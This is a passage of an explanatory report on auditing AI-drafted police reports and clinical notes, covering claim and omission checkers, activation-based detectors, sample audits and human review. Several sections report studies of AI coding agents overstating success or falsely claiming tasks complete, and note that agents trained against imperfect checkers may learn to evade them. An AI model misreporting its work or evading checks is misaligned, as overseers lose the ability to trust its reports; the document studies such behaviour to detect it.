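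Even when the source supports 90% of a record's claims, a single wrong claim could decide whether the search was legal. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2025 workshop on testing language models for British police. One participant said that the 5% missing from a 95% accurate transcript could contain a confession, while an 80% accurate transcript may lack only the "ums and ahs." The researchers recommend giving errors more weight the more harm they could do.

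The support rate also depends on how the reviewer splits the text into claims. If "searched the car" and "found nothing illegal" count as separate claims, the same draft scores ten out of eleven. Two products' scores are comparable only if reviewers split both sets of records by the same rule.

### Deciding what is material

Checking for omissions is harder than checking claims because someone has to decide what the report should include. A reviewer can check the time of a traffic stop against the recording, but whether the report should mention that it was raining depends on what the report is for. The rain is irrelevant to the search of the car, but it would matter if the car had hit another one.

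People and models disagree about how important a detail is. Fox and Markham's team had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18. When two models graded details by a written set of rules, it was 0.66. The second test also used a different pair of models and different details, so the rules may not explain all of the difference, but writing them down takes little effort.

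Ogbonna and colleagues say police officers also differ over what a good summary should contain, and suggest having prosecutors and other lawyers help test these systems. A defense lawyer would probably consider "Go ahead and get it" one of the most important lines to include in a summary of the traffic stop, while a patrol supervisor might leave it out.

The reviewer's instructions can change the result more than the choice of reviewer. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes from 142 consultations. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from another developer then decided which to count, and a third model settled their disagreements. In a sample of 1,295 possible errors, a model told to reject any it could defensibly reject kept 9.3%. The same model kept 79.0% when told to keep whatever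 a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, although the notes and the evidence were the same.

The audit's main figure, errors in 31.3% of notes, uses the strict rule. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict reviewers had considered important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. That suggests the strict rule misses real errors, though the clinicians also accepted nearly everything else the team showed them. The choice of rule also affected the comparison between products. The share of possible errors that counted was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict rule, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient rule, and two of the products swapped ranks. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the reviewers' instructions.

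### Why framing gets a perfect score

The slanted draft of the traffic stop, which moved the officer's permission to the end, has a support rate of 100% and an omission rate of zero. It covers nine of the twelve facts, as many as the faithful draft, so a reviewer who had only the scores could not tell the two apart.

To detect framing, a police department would have to test what people conclude. It could show the video to one group, give the report to another, and ask both whether the driver was cooperating and whether he had permission to reach for the glove compartment. The groups have to be separate because people who have watched the video will interpret the report based on what they saw.

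Viewers and readers could also differ because of the video itself, since viewers hear tones of voice and see the scene from the officer's chest. To check for this, a third group could read the same facts as a plain list in time order. If this group agrees with the viewers and the report's readers do not, the wording or order of the report is the likely cause. With 100 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, so the test is impractical for single reports and makes more sense for a product or template that will shape thousands of them.

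Rickman's method, which changes only the person's gender in the source, takes less human work because software can compare the summaries. It detects only bias that depends on the detail the tester changes, so it would miss a product's tendency to make every driver sound evasive.

A different format can prevent some framing. Participants in the British workshop preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative because, as one put it, "we invent narratives" when reading prose. In a time-ordered list of the traffic stop, "Go ahead and get it" would have had to appear before the reach. Ogbonna and colleagues also recommend descriptive wording, such as that a suspect walked into the room at 5:03 p.m., rather than "walked suspiciously." Even with both measures, the record-writer still chooses which points to list.

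### Software that checks claims

Checking every claim by hand can take longer than writing the record, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37% of coding agents' reports, also built a checker called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the earlier conversation and action log. It looks for the kinds of error the team had already cataloged, such as overstated success, and gives the evidence for each verdict. As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

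On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of its flags were right (its precision). The baseline caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were right. The usual way to combine the two measures is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's F1 for unfaithful claims alone was 88.91%, which is a better guide for someone who mainly wants to catch errors.

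In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll," which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline missed it. In another, an agent reported that installing some software had created a particular file, as the installation normally does. FaithDetector flagged this claim because the agent never looked for the file afterwards, but the researchers had accepted it as a reasonable inference.

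The second case shows that the score partly measures agreement with the team's own labeling rules. The same researchers wrote the catalog of errors and labeled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. They also left out claims the available records could not settle, and a reviewer would still have to deal with those.

### When a person checks the checker

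Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got a much worse result from a model judge. In their study of agents' reports, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged the claims that simple rules could not match to an action. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

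The model found 67% of the claims supported and the person 36%. The model caught only 26 of the 63 claims that the person considered unsupported. They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%, but given how often each chose "supported," they would have agreed on about 45.5% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

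Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concluded that the judge was too lenient toward the agents and based none of their findings on its verdicts.

FaithDetector may have done so much better partly because it used GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than Haiku 4.5. The model cannot be the whole explanation, because the baseline also used Astra and still missed two-fifths of the unfaithful claims. Haiku also had harder claims to check, since the rules had already dealt with many that named a file or a command, while FaithDetector's test included both easy and hard claims.

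How doubtful claims are handled probably matters too. Yang and colleagues set aside claims that the records could not settle, whereas judges had to label each of the 99 claims supported or unsupported. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the judgments were "partial." Much of the disagreement may therefore concern claims with some support, which a lenient judge would label supported and a strict one unsupported.

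A model may also favor text written by models from its own family. Anthropic makes both Haiku and the agent software behind most of the sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned a comparison with another developer's model but did not run it, so nobody knows whether this affected the result. An institution that buys a checker should have people judge a sample of the institution's own records without seeing the checker's verdicts, then compare the two.

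### Reading a model's internal activations

A checker can also examine the model that writes the report. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. The detector takes the activations from the first step of a task, a few recent steps and the final step. A simple statistical classifier then estimates the risk that the agent will report a task as completed when it was not.

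The team trained and tested the detector on 3,210 runs by three small open models. The impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues' tests with broken tools and missing files. F1 was between 0.79 and 0.80, and AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen false report as riskier than a randomly chosen faithful one. The detector's F1 was on average 0.059 higher than the best model judge's, but the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are well behind current models.

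The design of the data inflates the F1 scores. Every false report came from a task that could not succeed, while most faithful reports came from separate tasks in which everything worked. A detector that flagged every impossible task would have an F1 of about 0.69 over the whole collection. MCAIR's score is only slightly higher, though it evidently detects more than whether a task could succeed.

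The method's main advantage is that it can warn before the agent writes its report. When a high risk score triggered a prompt to recheck the evidence, false claims of completion fell by an average of about 41 percentage points across six combinations of model and instructions. The method needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital or police department using a vendor's closed model does not have. It also covers only false claims that a task is complete, so it does not address an agent that finishes its task but misreports how many tests it ran.

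### Looking for omissions in clinical notes

Automated checks of the statements in a clinical note now come close to clinicians' judgments, but checks for omissions are much weaker. In a study by Chung and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete by their standard, and the other was the same note with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a standard AI judge scored both notes. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

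In real use, the judge gets one note, with no complete version to compare it with. Under those conditions, none of the eight judges could identify notes with omissions without also flagging far too many complete ones. The team's own production judge did little better than chance on omissions. The team's explanation is that an omission, unlike a fabrication, leaves the judge no text to examine.

The remedy was to list the facts first, as in the procedure above. One system had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grade their importance, and then check separately whether each was in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes, at 45 cents per note. A single long prompt with similar steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, for less than five cents per note, but it gave only a score. The more expensive system identified the missing fact, so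 a doctor doesn't have to reread the whole transcript to find it.

Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. Giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the gain. Averaging the verdicts afterwards also lost information, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In one test, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms. A hospital should therefore set its alarm for particular missing facts, such as an allergy, and use the omission rate to compare products.

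These systems still miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note. This error matters because a doctor in a hurry might read only that section. The list-based system flagged none of the 57 notes with this error. It was also poor at detecting fabrications, so it needs a claim checker alongside it.

The error rates also did not carry over to commercial scribes' notes. In a set of 261 such notes, the list-based system flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those that an earlier review had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission and 44.2% of the cleared ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed. After the team reset the prompt's threshold on these notes, those rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A buyer would have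 to reset the threshold on its own notes before relying on the flags.

### How often a flag is right

Whether a flag deserves attention depends on how common errors are as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of faulty records, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of sound ones. If p is the share of records that are faulty, then:

Share of flags that are right = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

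About 84% of flags are right when p = 0.37, the share of coding reports with an unfaithful claim. That falls to about 16% when p = 0.02, which might be the rate of serious errors in a well-run system. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 records. Its last row uses the rates of the list-based clinical system and assumes that 18% of notes have an omission, as doctors reported in the Davis pilot.

| Checker and records | Flags | Flags that are right | Faulty records missed |
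|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity and specificity, 37% faulty | 396 | 333 (84%) | 37 |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity, 2% faulty | 116 | 18 (16%) | 2 |
| 24.6% sensitivity, 97.3% specificity, 18% faulty | 66 | 44 (67%) | 136 |

In the second row, staff would find nothing wrong with five out of six flagged records and might soon stop looking carefully. A second checker that is equally accurate and makes independent errors could examine the 116 flagged records. It would flag about 26 of them, and about 16 of those (62%) would be faulty. However, the two checkers together would miss about four faulty records, while the first alone would miss about two.

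In the last row, by contrast, most flags are right, but about 15% of the notes that pass still have an omission. That is barely below the 18% among all notes before checking, so a doctor who assumes an unflagged note is complete gets almost no protection.

False alarms also add up across a long record. FaithDetector wrongly flagged only about 2.2% of faithful claims, but the reports in its test had about six claims each. If its errors are independent, about one in eight entirely faithful reports would get at least one false flag.

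### Sample audits

An institution can estimate its error rate by having people check a random sample of records in full. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 records is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p = 0.00994. So if 300 randomly chosen records contain no errors, the institution can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of records, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 records. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

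The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they would catch only half, finding no errors in 300 records puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 2%. The result also applies only to the mix of records in the sample. If ten of the 300 police reports concern car crashes, where speech recognition tends to do worst, finding no errors in those ten is still consistent with an error rate as high as 26% for crash reports. The department should therefore sample crashes separately and more heavily.

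The sample must include records that the automated checker passed. Auditing only the flagged ones would show how many flags are false, but not how many errors the checker misses.

### Planted facts and second writers

Serious errors may be too rare for an audit of ordinary records to find many, so an institution can also create test cases with known answers. It can plant a fact in the source, such as a drug allergy that a patient mentions in passing, and see whether the record-writer includes it. Or it can remove the allergy from a finished note and see whether the checker notices.

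Removing a fact from a note is difficult because the note may state it more than once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. If a tester deletes only one mention, the fact may still be in the note, and the tester may wrongly blame the checker for not reporting an omission.

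Invented cases can also be too easy. In the scribe audit, 43.4% of notes on recorded consultations between real doctors and actors had at least one error, compared with 18.3% of notes on scripted scenarios that Fox and colleagues had filled with traps. Participants in the British workshop warned that tidy artificial data can hide errors, and wanted tests with regional accents, shouting, whispering and several people talking at once.

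To test a checker of agents' reports, Yang and colleagues propose keeping the action log fixed and giving the checker three versions of the report: one that overstates the work, one that is faithful and one that hedges everything. A good checker should prefer the faithful version to the other two. They also warn that training an agent against an imperfect checker may teach it to evade the checker. A sensible precaution is to keep some test cases that neither the agent nor its developer has seen.

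A second system can also write its own record from the same source, without seeing the first record, and a person can then review the differences. This helps only when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each system omits a given fact 10% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both omit it only 1% of the time. But if half of each system's omissions happen because speech recognition lost the words from a transcript they share, both omit it more than 5% of the time, and comparing the records won't reveal those omissions.

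A shared transcript is the most obvious cause of shared errors, but a shared model, template or set of instructions could have a similar effect. Even separate products can make similar mistakes. The scribe audit grouped errors into broad types, such as invented patient details, and counted 330 cases in which at least one product made a given type of error on a given consultation. In 45 of these cases (13.6%), two or more products made that type of error. In ten telephone consultations where no physical examination took place, at least one of two products described examination findings.

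Using models from different developers helps less than their raw agreement might suggest. In the same audit, reviewers from two developers agreed on 86.2% of the possible errors, but because both rejected most of them, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.44. With the same strict instructions, one flagged 27.8% of a sample of notes and the other 54.8%. A person can investigate such differences, but agreement does not prove that both reviewers are right. For a record that matters, the second writer should work from the original recording with a different speech recognition system, and where possible from a different source, such as the video.

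## Human review and signature

The main safeguard for most AI-drafted notes and police reports is the person who signs them. The signer was usually there and is supposed to add anything the source missed. The signature is also supposed to show that somebody checked the draft, and it gives later readers someone to question. A lawyer can ask an officer why he searched a car, but can't usefully ask a language model. The law often requires the signature, and signing a false record carries legal risk, but neither guarantees that the signer read the draft carefully.

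In one telephone consultation in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe's note nevertheless included a physical examination section that described the rash. The clinician who took the call could catch this error from memory, without a transcript. But if they signed the note without reading it, the next doctor would have a signed record of an examination that never took place.

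Not every reviewer witnessed the events in the record. The engineer who accepts an AI agent's summary did not watch the agent work, and the sergeant who approves an arrest report was usually somewhere else. They can check the text and take responsibility for it, but they can't compare it with their own memory of what happened.

When software writes the first draft, even a signer who witnessed the events reviews an account instead of writing one. The law professor Andrew Ferguson considers that writing a safeguard. But according to a Jotwell review of his work, police reports were often boilerplate before AI, with little changed except the names and dates. An officer who copied most of a report from the last one was already skipping much of the writing.

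### Time saved and time for checking

Police departments buy these tools to save time, but checking their output also takes time. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. Researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The AI made no significant difference to how long reports took. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result.

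In the main analysis, reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the 95% interval ran from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more because a few reports took extremely long. Without the 23 reports that took four hours or more, the AI group was about two minutes slower, with an interval from six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. The trial is therefore consistent with a small time saving on ordinary reports, but not with the 82% saving reported by an officer quoted in Axon's publicity, which would have cut about 45 minutes from the department's average of 55.

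The officer may have meant only the time spent writing the narrative. Adams and colleagues timed the whole report, which also includes separate entries for every witness, suspect and piece of property. They suggest that this data entry, and the templates that many officers already used, left little time for the software to save.

The timings do not show how carefully officers checked the drafts. Their training stressed review, and if they used the time saved on typing to check the text, their total time would be the same as if the tool had saved none. Ian Adams, who led the study, told KQED that it covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time."

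Later results for other tools are no more encouraging. In comments published by the ACLU, Adams cites a 2025 evaluation by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which an AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. He also cites a 2026 study in which clinical scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, among clinicians who had chosen to use them.

If the savings are this small, a thorough review can easily take more time than the draft saves. The invented traffic stop used earlier lasted 17 minutes, so watching the recording once would take nearly three times as long as the largest saving consistent with the Manchester results for ordinary reports.

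### Reviewers who did not see the event

In many departments, a supervisor has to approve an officer's report. In 2026, Adams et al. tested whether these supervisors notice any difference in AI-assisted reports. They recruited 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The reviewers made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

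The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports used AI. They rated the two groups about the same on overall quality, but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Ian Adams estimates that using AI moved a report from about the 50th percentile of perceived accuracy to the 36th. Yet the reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. The experiment estimated six effects on quality, and even if AI made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value as low as the one for accuracy about a fifth of the time. All six estimates were negative, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the same people rated the same reports and the estimates therefore tend to move together. The matching approval rates are uncertain too. If the AI reports received a quarter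 of the evaluations, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

These supervisors rejected nearly four in five reports, but they approved AI reports at the same rate as other reports, despite doubting them and rating them less complete. A tool that works only from a transcript is bound to leave gaps. An institution that relies on supervisors to catch what the microphone missed would need to tell them what to look for.

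The reviewers had not seen the events, so their ratings measure only how accurate the reports seemed. They could notice contradictions, missing steps or unlikely claims. They would probably accept a false statement that a driver agreed to a search, because drivers often agree, but they might suspect a mistake if a report correctly said that the driver objected and the officer searched anyway. The lower ratings suggest that AI reports raise more doubts in experienced readers, but finding out whether they contain more errors requires comparing them with the footage.

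Experienced police managers couldn't identify the AI reports and approved them as often as the other reports. The ACLU's conclusion that these managers "seem to recognize" AI as a step backward in accuracy is therefore too generous to them.

Axon, which has an interest in the result, ran a double-blind study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. Twenty-four outside experts scored 59 narratives of each kind from 1 to 5. Draft One narratives scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two kinds scored nearly the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

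The experts did not score accuracy, so the study did not test the claim in Axon's summary that careful calibration keeps the narratives "factual and reliable." Axon also chose the reports, from customers who had agreed to share their data, and did not randomly assign officers to use the software. Officers who adopt a new tool early may write better reports than their colleagues even without it.

Axon found that Draft One narratives used fewer "very active" words, such as "run," to describe suspects, and suggests that this may better support the presumption of innocence. But if a suspect did run, the calmer wording may instead mean that the microphone didn't pick it up.

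Only Adams et al. asked about accuracy, so the two studies don't contradict each other on it. They differ on style, though polished prose could produce both results. Axon's experts found the AI narratives clearer, while in the computer analysis by Adams et al., AI reports had more complex language and were harder to read.

### When the signer remembers the draft

A signer who was at the event is supposed to compare the draft with an independent memory of it, but reading the draft can change that memory. Psychologists have studied the misinformation effect, in which people who read something false about an event later report it as their own recollection, for half a century.

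*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how false information in AI-written police reports affects readers. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests and rated their impressions. The false report significantly impaired readers' memory and affected how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

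Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Both were largely effective. On a conference poster about the experiment, they more cautiously describe the safeguards as giving "partial protection."

The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer would have lived through it and might have a stronger memory to check the draft against. But the officer might also be tired or have handled several similar calls that week, and may well identify with the police. The experiment shows that the problem is real, but not how often it affects officers.

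Suppose the officer in the traffic stop reads the sentence "He agreed to a search of the car" in the faulty draft the next morning. The officer remembers asking and vaguely pictures the driver nodding, so he signs. Months later he testifies that the driver agreed. The prosecutor now seems to have two pieces of evidence, the report and the officer's memory, but both come from the same sentence. Cross-examination may not expose the mistake, because the officer believes his testimony.

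False memories can also last. In *Conversational AI powered by large language models amplifies false memories*, a chatbot that interviewed witnesses produced over three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition. A week later, the number had not fallen, and people were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was. Answering a chatbot's questions is different from reading a draft, but a similar lasting effect would matter because officers often testify much more than a week after signing.

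The ACLU considers memory contamination one of the problems with AI-assisted reports that are "not even theoretically solvable." The experiment by Spearing and colleagues gives some reason to think institutions can at least reduce it. An accurate draft may also remind a tired officer of things that really happened, but the officer cannot easily tell a restored memory from a false one.

### What clinicians change and miss

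Clinicians usually review a draft within hours, while they still remember the visit. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, the vendor's data covered edits to 960 notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may read a note and leave it unedited. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many notes may have needed no changes. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing "continue metformin" to "stop metformin" replaces one word, while a physician who dislikes the software's style may rewrite half a page without correcting a fact. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking unedited notes over time, which could help a hospital notice if its physicians are becoming less vigilant.

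In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 clinicians reviewed 248 drafts, adding a median of 50 words per note and deleting a median of zero. Clinicians fix an omission by adding words, but they usually have to delete or replace words to remove a fabrication. Word counts alone cannot show whether the drafts contained few fabrications or the clinicians were better at seeing what was missing than what was wrong.

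*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit drafts to correct mistakes and restore missing details, but also to suit their specialty and to support billing or a possible legal defense. They edit the assessment and plan most heavily. Some use the AI scribe only for sections where they trust it, which may be a sensible use of limited attention.

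British general practitioners' own estimates of how much they correct also vary widely. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Forty-four percent said they found errors in 10–30% of it, which doesn't count any errors they missed.

In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors, which let the researchers count how many were missed. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did roughly as well on omissions as on wrong statements. At that rate, most errors would reach the patient. Fox and colleagues also cite a test in which radiologists looked for missing words that they could detect from the text alone. The twelve readers caught 62% on average,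 but individual scores varied widely, from 42% to 92%.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an AI-written draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the draft removed the statement, but the least experienced physician left it in. A single error is weak evidence about the effect of experience, but a hospital that gives the paperwork to its most junior doctors should take it seriously.

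The same audit found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Many of the omissions may therefore have been details that doctors considered unimportant.

Review can work well in some settings. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may not do as well with AI drafts, because a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly, while speech recognition often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence. The paper also cites simulations in which editing an AI draft took 4.5 minutes on average. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

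### Designing a better review

An institution can build specific steps into the review instead of telling people to "review carefully." That instruction is easy to give, but it leaves them to decide what careful means.

One option is to have the signer write an account before seeing the draft. A police officer could write down why he searched the car, and a surgeon could dictate any complications and the reasons for unusual decisions. A few sentences may be enough, since the aim is to record what the microphone or camera could not. This takes up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

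In the closest experiment, *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020), 97 students wore simulated chest cameras while watching a staged theft in virtual reality. A week later, half of them wrote a statement. Half of each group then watched their own footage, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, those who had already written a statement could change it, and the others wrote their first.

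Those who watched the footage gave about 45 correct details on average, compared with 29 for those who did not, and about 98% of their details were accurate, compared with 90%. But they tended to leave out things they had seen that the camera had not recorded. Such details made up 4% of their correct details, compared with 8% for those who had not watched.

Writing a statement before watching the footage did not prevent this. After watching, people who already had a statement added an average of 10.5 correct details but deleted 2.3 correct ones, mostly things that had happened off camera. They seem to have trusted the camera over their own memory of what they had seen. If an AI draft has the same effect, an early account will help only if the institution keeps it as a separate document and puts later corrections in an addendum. But the two versions will then differ, and a lawyer could use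 even honest corrections to attack a witness. The students who watched their footage changed nearly 16 details on average.

Another step is to use forced blanks, like the placeholders in Draft One. In Axon's study, a sample draft about a speeding stop has seven. One is for how the officer determined the driver's speed, which matters to the case and may not be clear from the audio. Others are for "any" anomalies in the license or "any" final safety advice, and an officer in a hurry may fill these with routine phrases. Blanks take little effort to complete, but none of the studies above measured whether they reduce errors.

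Draft One can also insert deliberate errors for the officer to correct. This can reveal that an officer has not read the draft at all. But an officer who notices an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible false one. The department also has to make certain that no planted error remains in a signed report.

Linking each claim to its source makes the check faster, because the signer can click on "He agreed to a search" and hear the driver's answer. These links are most useful for catching fabrications. To help the signer catch omissions, the software should also list important events in the source that the draft does not mention.

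*CARE (2026)* tested something similar with three clinicians, who reviewed medical summaries with and without highlighted warnings about possible omissions and fabrications. Without warnings, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, according to Fox and colleagues. With warnings, the software covered 56.7% and the clinicians found another 22.3%. These figures overstate the improvement, because an omission counted as covered even if the clinician ignored the warning. All three clinicians found more omissions themselves with the warnings on, but nobody scored their final summaries. Each review also had about 25 omission warnings, which is a lot to get through in a busy clinic.

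For serious events, such as a use of force or an unexpected injury during surgery, the signer should watch the relevant footage. Spearing and colleagues' experiment supports this, as does the higher accuracy of the students who watched their footage. However, in an earlier study described by Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the video did not support it. Watching the footage before reading the draft would make sense, so that the draft does not influence what the viewer sees, but these experiments did not test that order.

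| Review step | Main benefit | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short account first | Preserves reasons and off-camera details | A few minutes; two versions that may conflict | One student experiment with footage; works only if the first version survives |
| Fill forced blanks | Marks some gaps in the source | Little time; risk of routine answers | In commercial use, but no measured effect on errors |
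| Look actively for errors | Helps protect memory from a false draft | Reading time | One experiment with 432 people |
| Link claims and flag omissions | Takes the signer to the evidence | Software, testing and many flags to read | One small test of flags, with three clinicians |
| Watch the footage | Corrects both the draft and the signer's memory | At least the length of the relevant recording | Two experiments in favor; one shows that a false report can still mislead |

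Few institutions could carry out every step for every record. Roughly three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so most cannot build or test a claim-linking system themselves. Even a small department can ask an officer for two or three sentences before showing them the draft, and require footage review whenever someone was hurt, force was used or the legality of a search is in question. For a routine report, such as one about a stolen bicycle, reading the draft specifically to find mistakes is probably enough.

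## Keeping drafts, sources and logs that can be trusted later

An officer's own short account, like most other evidence of how a record was made, is useful later only if the department keeps it. Suppose the officer in the invented traffic stop signs the faulty draft, so the report on file records that the driver agreed to a search. A year later the driver says he objected. No one can tell from the signed report whether the speech recognizer misheard him, the model filled in the usual answer, or the officer changed a correct sentence. The department would need to respond differently to each of these errors.

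| What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The source: the recording, the transcript, and anything the officer typed or dictated | Whether the record is faithful |
| The first draft | Whether a statement was there before anyone edited the text |
| Each edit, with a name and time | Who changed a statement, and when |
| The model, its version, instructions and settings | Which other records may contain the same error |
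| The signature, its time and the exact text signed | Who vouched for the record, and for which version |

The transcript is worth keeping along with the recording because the model worked from the transcript. If the final record wrongly says that a man agreed to something, the transcript and first draft can show where the error arose. If the transcript contains "I'd rather you didn't" and the first draft contains "He agreed," the error arose in drafting. If the transcript contains "I'd rather you did," speech recognition caused the error. If the first draft correctly reports the objection, a person changed it later.

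A department can't recover a lost first draft by running the software again. The vendor may have replaced the model, and language models usually generate text partly at random, so even the same model can produce a different draft from the same transcript.

### The dispute over Draft One

In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. At a roundtable about the product, an Axon manager said this was "by design," because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor and pointed out that officers never had to save every version of a report they typed. EFF answered that one person writes a word-processed draft, but an AI-assisted report comes from both the company and the officer.

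Axon was right about existing practice. But an officer who edited an AI draft may not remember which sentences were already there, whereas one who typed the whole report can be asked about any of it. EFF's objection is strongest for the first draft, and the comparison with a word processor is fairer for the officer's later edits.

Some departments could not tell which reports had begun as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in every such report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon had been tracking the use of Draft One internally, and it exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

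Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, which it scheduled for December 2025 and describes in its May 2026 user guide. The option is available only in the United States and is off by default, which Axon says prevents departments from storing drafts before they have updated their policies. When a department turns it on, the software saves the draft as the officer first saw it, without any deliberate errors added afterwards. It does not save edited versions. Staff with the right permission can look up drafts by officer, recording or report, and the audit trail shows when someone downloads or deletes one.

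The biggest remaining gap is in the sources, because the system does not store the details an officer adds before generating a draft. The officer can speak or type extra details for the software to work into the narrative, or generate a narrative from those details alone, with no recording. The audit trail shows only that the officer added something. If the officer typed "he agreed to a search," the sentence would appear in the saved first draft, and anyone who compared the draft with the footage would probably blame the AI. In Axon's own records system, the software also uses whatever the officer has already entered in the other fields of the report, so a department would need to keep those entries as they were when the draft was generated.

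Drafts can also be deleted before the reports made from them. One setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they keep reports longer than recordings. If a department redacts the narrative because a court order or similar process requires it to seal part of an incident, the software deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

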